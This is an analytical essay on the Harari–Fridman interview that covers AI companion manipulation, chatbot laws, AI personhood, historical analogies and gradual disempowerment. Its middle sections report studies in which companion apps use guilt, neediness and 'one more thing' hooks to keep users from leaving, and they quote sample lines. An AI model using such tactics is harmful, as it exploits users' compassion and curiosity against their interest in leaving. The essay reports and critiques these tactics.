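At 0:32 Fridman described an experiment, inspired by a YouTube video, in which he made several Roomba robot vacuums scream when he touched or kicked them or when they ran into a wall. He found the illusion of suffering as powerful as suffering itself. He also imagined an AI that pleads with its user or jealously asks where the user has been.

Fridman then asked whether this should be illegal. Harari said it should be when people deliberately build an AI to exploit human compassion while assuming it has no consciousness. For cases where something like consciousness emerges spontaneously, he asked only for great care in interpreting it. The Roombas would presumably be legal, since Fridman wasn't trying to gain anything from anyone.

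Many real cases fall between the two that Harari described. Language models learn from writing in which people often beg one another to stay, so a chatbot may plead even though no programmer decided that it should. Suppose the company notices that the pleading keeps customers online and leaves it in. Under a ban that depends on intention, a judge would have to decide whether the company had designed the manipulation, probably by examining its internal emails.

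Commercial companions do behave this way. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used tactics such as guilt, hints of something to miss or even imaginary physical restraint to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. Companion apps evidently don't have to use these tactics, and the owner's motives may well affect whether they do.

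The same researchers tested almost exactly the plea that Fridman had imagined. In their experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" was the weakest of the manipulative replies, but people who received it stayed for 42 seconds. In the strongest, the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before the user went. People who received that reply stayed for 98 seconds and sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who received the polite goodbye.

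This complicates Harari's proposal, because a ban on feigned suffering wouldn't cover appeals to curiosity, which worked much better than appeals to compassion. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed. Among those who wrote back after the plea, about half were polite and a fifth pushed back, including one who told the chatbot, "you're going to stop existing lol". In a further experiment, needy and coercive messages made people feel most manipulated and most inclined to quit the app.

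But pleas may work better on people who have had a companion for months than on people who have known one for fifteen minutes. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs and made them feel responsible for meeting those needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love, and she did.

Fridman asks about unplugging an AI that people love. Doing so may hurt those people even if the AI can't suffer. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play. At the end of the British trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. A company that retires a companion arguably owes its users some warning.

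### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must tell users that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is artificial. People can sue over violations. The law is mostly about disclosure, so it does little about chatbots that flatter users or discourage them from leaving.

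Oregon and Washington went further in March 2026, with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law comes close to the ban Harari wanted. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that operators must take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor through excessive praise, imitation romance, or simulated distress, loneliness or guilt. In Oregon, a companion may not generate a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to end the conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Rules about what the chatbot produces avoid having to prove what its maker intended. Oregon also set damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee has barred AI systems from posing as licensed mental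 health professionals since July.

These bans on simulated distress protect only minors, although the people who lingered after the plea in the goodbye experiment were adults with an average age of 42. Coverage also depends on how each state defines a companion. Gluck thinks the definitions in California and Washington may include general-purpose assistants, which most of the British adults had used for company. Oregon's definition is narrower and covers only systems that, among other things, remember the user and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics.

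China's internet regulator proposed broader protection in December 2025. Its draft rules for humanlike AI services would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and would bar providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users of any age who want to leave. A rule like that would cover both the "one more thing" trick and the tears.

### Will the law treat AI as a person?

Harari predicts that people, and then the law, will come to treat AI as conscious. The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some support for the first part. A month with a warm model raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, compared with a month with a cold one, although most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect.

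The step from attachment to legal personhood is weaker. Harari drew a comparison with dogs. Owners' affection has helped win dogs laws against cruelty, but dogs are still property in most places, so attachment can evidently bring some legal protection without personhood.

Harari made a different argument at Davos in January 2026. In the talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he says that AIs are "obviously not persons", since they have neither a body nor a mind. But a legal person is just anything the law gives rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Corporations qualify in many countries, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Humans make the decisions for all of these, whereas an AI could soon run a company or file a lawsuit by itself. Harari asked the leaders in the room whether they would allow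 this, and what they would do if the United States recognized millions of AI persons and their companies came looking for business.

This is the better argument because it doesn't depend on consciousness or affection. A government might recognize AI companies simply to attract investment. But Harari doesn't show that any government is about to do so, and human owners can already get most of the commercial benefit by having an AI run their company.

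In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, took a position closer to Harari's earlier worry. He expected "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years and feared that people would campaign for its rights and even its citizenship. He proposed that developers not build systems that seem conscious. This is stricter than Harari's ban, which applies only when someone intends to manipulate people.

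State legislatures have so far moved against both of Harari's scenarios. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI and for natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or serving as company directors, and forbid people to marry them.

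## Is AI different from earlier technologies that people feared?

Harari told Fridman that when people hear warnings about AI, many reply that "we've been here before" with radio, the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, which frightened people but turned out okay. Fridman didn't press this argument himself, but a month earlier he had interviewed Marc Andreessen, who does. Andreessen co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI. According to the episode outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast's page, he and Fridman spent about eight minutes on why AI will save the world and half an hour on its dangers.

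### The case from history

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argues that people have met each important invention with a moral panic, and gives electric light, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He admits that many technologies have done harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. He objects that panic inflates reasonable concerns until the serious ones are harder to deal with.

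Andreessen's essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, is most convincing on jobs. He explains that people who expect machines to cause mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work. If a machine makes shirts cheaper, families spend the money they save on something else, and the businesses that sell it hire people. Workers with better machines also produce more, so employers compete for them and wages rise. He notes that people feared mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

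The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, why they are missing from the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old technology scares that Andreessen cites. In the 1920s, public health scientists correctly warned that leaded gasoline would poison people, which it did for most of a century. A collection of false alarms shows that people often panic over nothing, but finding out how often such warnings are right would require collecting the true alarms as well.

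### Failed experiments

Harari partly agrees with the optimists. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript (0:16 to 0:20), he says that people eventually learned to use electricity, trains and radio to build better societies, but went through "failed experiments" in how to run an industrial society along the way. He counts European imperialism, communism and Nazism among them. He says similar failures with AI and bioengineering could kill hundreds of millions of people and maybe destroy the human species. He adds that the people who look back and call the outcome fine are descendants of the survivors, and that those for whom it wasn't fine "are just not here".

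Industry didn't cause those regimes in any simple way. Spain conquered Mexico in 1521, long before there were factories to supply. Communists took power in Russia and China when both were mostly peasant countries, and Britain and Sweden industrialized without a fascist government. But industry did help Europeans conquer Africa and the Nazis murder millions. So Harari can defend the smaller claim that a powerful technology makes bad politics deadlier. Andreessen would hardly object, since he agrees that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

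The point about survivors matters most for extinction. Historians can count the victims of Nazism, and readers can weigh those deaths, but nobody would be left to look back on a technology that killed everyone. Humanity's record of surviving its inventions is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because anyone able to examine that record must belong to a species that has survived so far.

Slower wage growth is a less dramatic harm, and easier to measure. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. If pay had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30 percent more. Much of the difference went to profits. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent. War with France and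 a fast-growing population, as well as machines, probably held wages down in the earlier period.

Andreessen's claim that technology brings higher wages is true of Britain by 1900, but someone who started work in 1780 didn't live to see it. His explanation also has trouble with the delay. He says that employers have to pay workers more as they become more productive or lose them to rivals, and for two generations British employers mostly got away with paying them little more. (Strictly, he means the output of one additional worker, which can stagnate while the average rises. That is small comfort to the worker.)

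Harari's use of history is also awkward. At 1:24, he rejects a comparison between Israel and apartheid South Africa, saying that as a historian he generally doesn't like historical analogies because there are always key differences. Later in the interview he argues that AI is unlike any earlier technology. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution is equally weak evidence for the hundreds of millions of deaths he warns of and for the boom that Andreessen expects.

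### Tools and agents

For Harari, the most important difference is that AI can decide things on its own, which no tool before it could do (2:01). Earlier tools gave people power because people had to decide how to use them. An atom bomb can't choose which city to destroy, but an autonomous weapon can choose whom to kill, and AI already helps decide who gets a loan or a job.

AI isn't quite the first technology to act without a person deciding each action. A landmine kills without anyone deciding at that moment that it should, and autopilots have kept aircraft level for more than a century. In May 2010, a trading program instructed to sell futures contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, helped set off a crash in which the Dow Jones index was briefly down nearly a thousand points. In each of these cases a person had fixed the rule in advance, whereas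 an agent based on a language model is given a goal and works out steps that nobody listed for it.

Such agents are now ordinary consumer products that can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. If a woman asks for help with her sister's birthday, the agent might choose the shop, the present and the wording of the card. This fits Harari's description of AI as something that decides, but also Andreessen's description of AI as something people own and control, as long as she can disconnect her accounts.

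Andreessen also argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Harari's distinction between intelligence and consciousness answers this rather well. A chess program isn't alive and feels nothing, but it still finds moves that beat people who are trying to stop it. Andreessen's own predictions also don't fit the comparison with a toaster. Jacobs points out that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". Elsewhere in the essay on the a16z site, Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

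Andreessen has kept to his general view since. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), which discusses the new agents, he still describes AI as an addition to human thinking more than a replacement for it. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that many common fears come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity.

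Harari has become blunter. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records a conversation in London on 5 October in which he said that AIs "are agents, not tools". He also said that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. This argument is hard to reconcile with his own theory of history. He told Fridman that Neanderthals had bigger brains than *Homo sapiens*, and that humans came to rule the planet because they cooperated in large numbers. Politicians and employers also often give orders to scientists who are cleverer than they are. Harari's theory implies that people should worry most about AI systems that can cooperate with one another or win human cooperation.

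### Ideas and illusions

Harari also claims that AI is the first tool that can create new ideas, whereas a printing press can only copy them. This was open to dispute in 2023, and Harari said a few minutes later that AI was mostly digesting human culture. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, so the system didn't do it "entirely by itself", as Harari had put it. But AlphaProof found the proofs without being given them, which a printing press can't do.

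Harari thinks that people can't resist the ideas that AI produces. "To resist an idea, you need to have some vision of the creative process", he told Fridman. AlphaProof's proofs suggest that people can judge an idea without knowing how it was created. The program Lean checked every step, so mathematicians can accept the proofs, or could have rejected them, without knowing how AlphaProof came up with them. Knowing the source matters more for ideas that nobody can check, such as a myth about a nation's past or a song that makes one group look contemptible.

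Harari's larger fear is that an alien intelligence will make most of the stories, images and songs. He calls this a "spiritual enslavement" that people couldn't escape, because the AI would understand them but they wouldn't understand it. In his essay for The Economist, as quoted by Econlib, he warns of "a curtain of illusions" that people might not even realize is there. That makes the fear very hard to test, because if people don't notice any illusions, Harari can say that the curtain has worked.

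Harari himself says that people have always lived among fictions made up by others, so he needs to show that fictions made by AI would be worse. One reason they might be is that human storytellers usually have to live in the society they shape. A king who falsely tells his people that the harvest is fine will soon run out of bread too. But hunger would also expose the lie if an AI told it, and reality limits many illusions in this way. It does much less to correct a story that blames a minority for the bad harvest. The persuasion experiments found worrying effects, but these fall far short of enslavement.

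### Losing power without a takeover

Harari told Fridman that he was less afraid of killer robots than of AI gradually gaining power until people lose control of their lives. He said little about how that would happen. When a bank lets an AI decide on loans, the loan officer loses power, but the bank's managers may gain some.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, people lose the influence that came with being needed, even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty falls behind competitors that replace theirs. The losses also reinforce one another, for instance when companies that no longer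 need workers lobby a government that no longer depends on those workers' taxes.

Countries that depend on oil revenue give a rough idea of what this might be like. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, and many are dictatorships. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that it helps to have strong institutions first.

One objection is that people can keep power without being useful to the economy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. People might also use AI to notice the danger and stop it, if the AI does what they ask. Kulveit and colleagues don't think obedient AI would be enough, because an AI that obeys a company will help it replace its staff. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No one knows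 how long votes would protect people whose work nobody needed.

Andreessen thinks that if machines replaced all existing human labor, prices would fall to almost nothing, spending power would soar, and new industries would employ as many people and AI systems as they could. Even if he is right, this mostly addresses living standards, since people could be rich and still have little say in how their society is run.

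### A regulator, or a dollar for the mind

In the Economist essay, Harari wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new technology. Companies would have to make AI tools safe before releasing them, just as drug companies must test for short-term and long-term side effects. Researchers can run such trials, and the four-week British trial of AI companions found signs of dependence that a quick check before release would have missed. But a drug trial usually tests one medicine for one condition, whereas a language model has thousands of uses. Some of the effects Harari fears, such as strangers no longer trusting one another online, might appear only after millions of people were using the model.

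The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib in May 2023, shared some of Harari's worry. He described a race between building something like intelligence and educating people well enough that swindlers and tyrants can't use it to dominate them. He thinks the future is bleak if the machines win. But he called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from the robots, since it might send the robots after disobedient citizens. He would rather leave AI free, with many people, companies and governments sharing it.

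Harari gives evidence for this fear in the same interview with Fridman. At 1:22 he says that Israel's surveillance technology has made it much easier to control 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank against their will, with fewer soldiers, and that Israel exports such systems to "unsavory regimes". But the example also counts against Lemieux's remedy. Governments can buy or build surveillance systems whether or not anyone licenses chatbots, so leaving AI unregulated wouldn't stop them. An agency that can refuse a release also has much less power than a state that runs the AI itself, although a government could still use the agency to favor systems that flatter the government.

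a16z's essay raises a different problem, that large companies may welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. Andreessen says this happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms aimed at banks that were "too big to fail" left them much larger. It is a fair warning, though his firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain if there are fewer rules. He would rather enforce existing laws, ban new bad uses as people identify them, and have people prove that they are real with cryptographic signatures. He says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't already illegal. Companion apps that beg their users not to leave are a good counterexample, since most adults have no legal protection from them.

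Caution can also do harm. In Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, Andreessen says that nuclear power "was basically put on a shelf for 50 years" because people associated it with nuclear weapons. An AI regulator modeled on drug regulators could make the same kind of mistake, and it would be hard to count the patients who missed out on a better diagnosis.

Harari's proposal to Fridman was gentler. He said that for every dollar and minute spent on AI, people should spend another on developing the human mind (2:08). He worries that people will let AI take over before they understand themselves. Governments can pay for schools and psychology research, but it is hard to see what else the money would buy. Harari says the deepest insights are non-verbal, and he looks for them by meditating for two hours a day and going on silent retreats of up to 60 days. Even if many people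 developed their minds this way, AI companies would still need regulation.

### What Harari has asked for since

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari repeated that AI can make decisions and create ideas. He also offered a better historical example than the ones he gave Fridman, because in this one the technology did spread the harmful idea. Printers in early modern Europe helped make a witch-hunting manual a bestseller, while Copernicus's book on the planets sold poorly. The witch hunts killed some 40,000 to 50,000 people. Harari largely credits institutions that look for their own mistakes for modern science, and he wants societies to have strong institutions of this kind before they rely on AI. At Davos in January 2026, he turned to legal personhood.

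Harari's position on developing AI has shifted more than once. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Four months later he told Fridman that how companies deploy AI matters more than how they develop it. In October 2025 he supported a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

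When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in October 2026 whether AI development should stop or pause, he said that this was "obviously not what we advocate". According to The Nerve, he wants people to use existing AI in medicine and transport, and he called the race to superintelligence unsafe and "almost religious". He now objects to developing one kind of AI, however carefully it is deployed. That kind is hard to separate from the rest, because a model that gets better at diagnosing diseases may get better at nearly everything else too. A company could therefore approach superintelligence while working on medicine.
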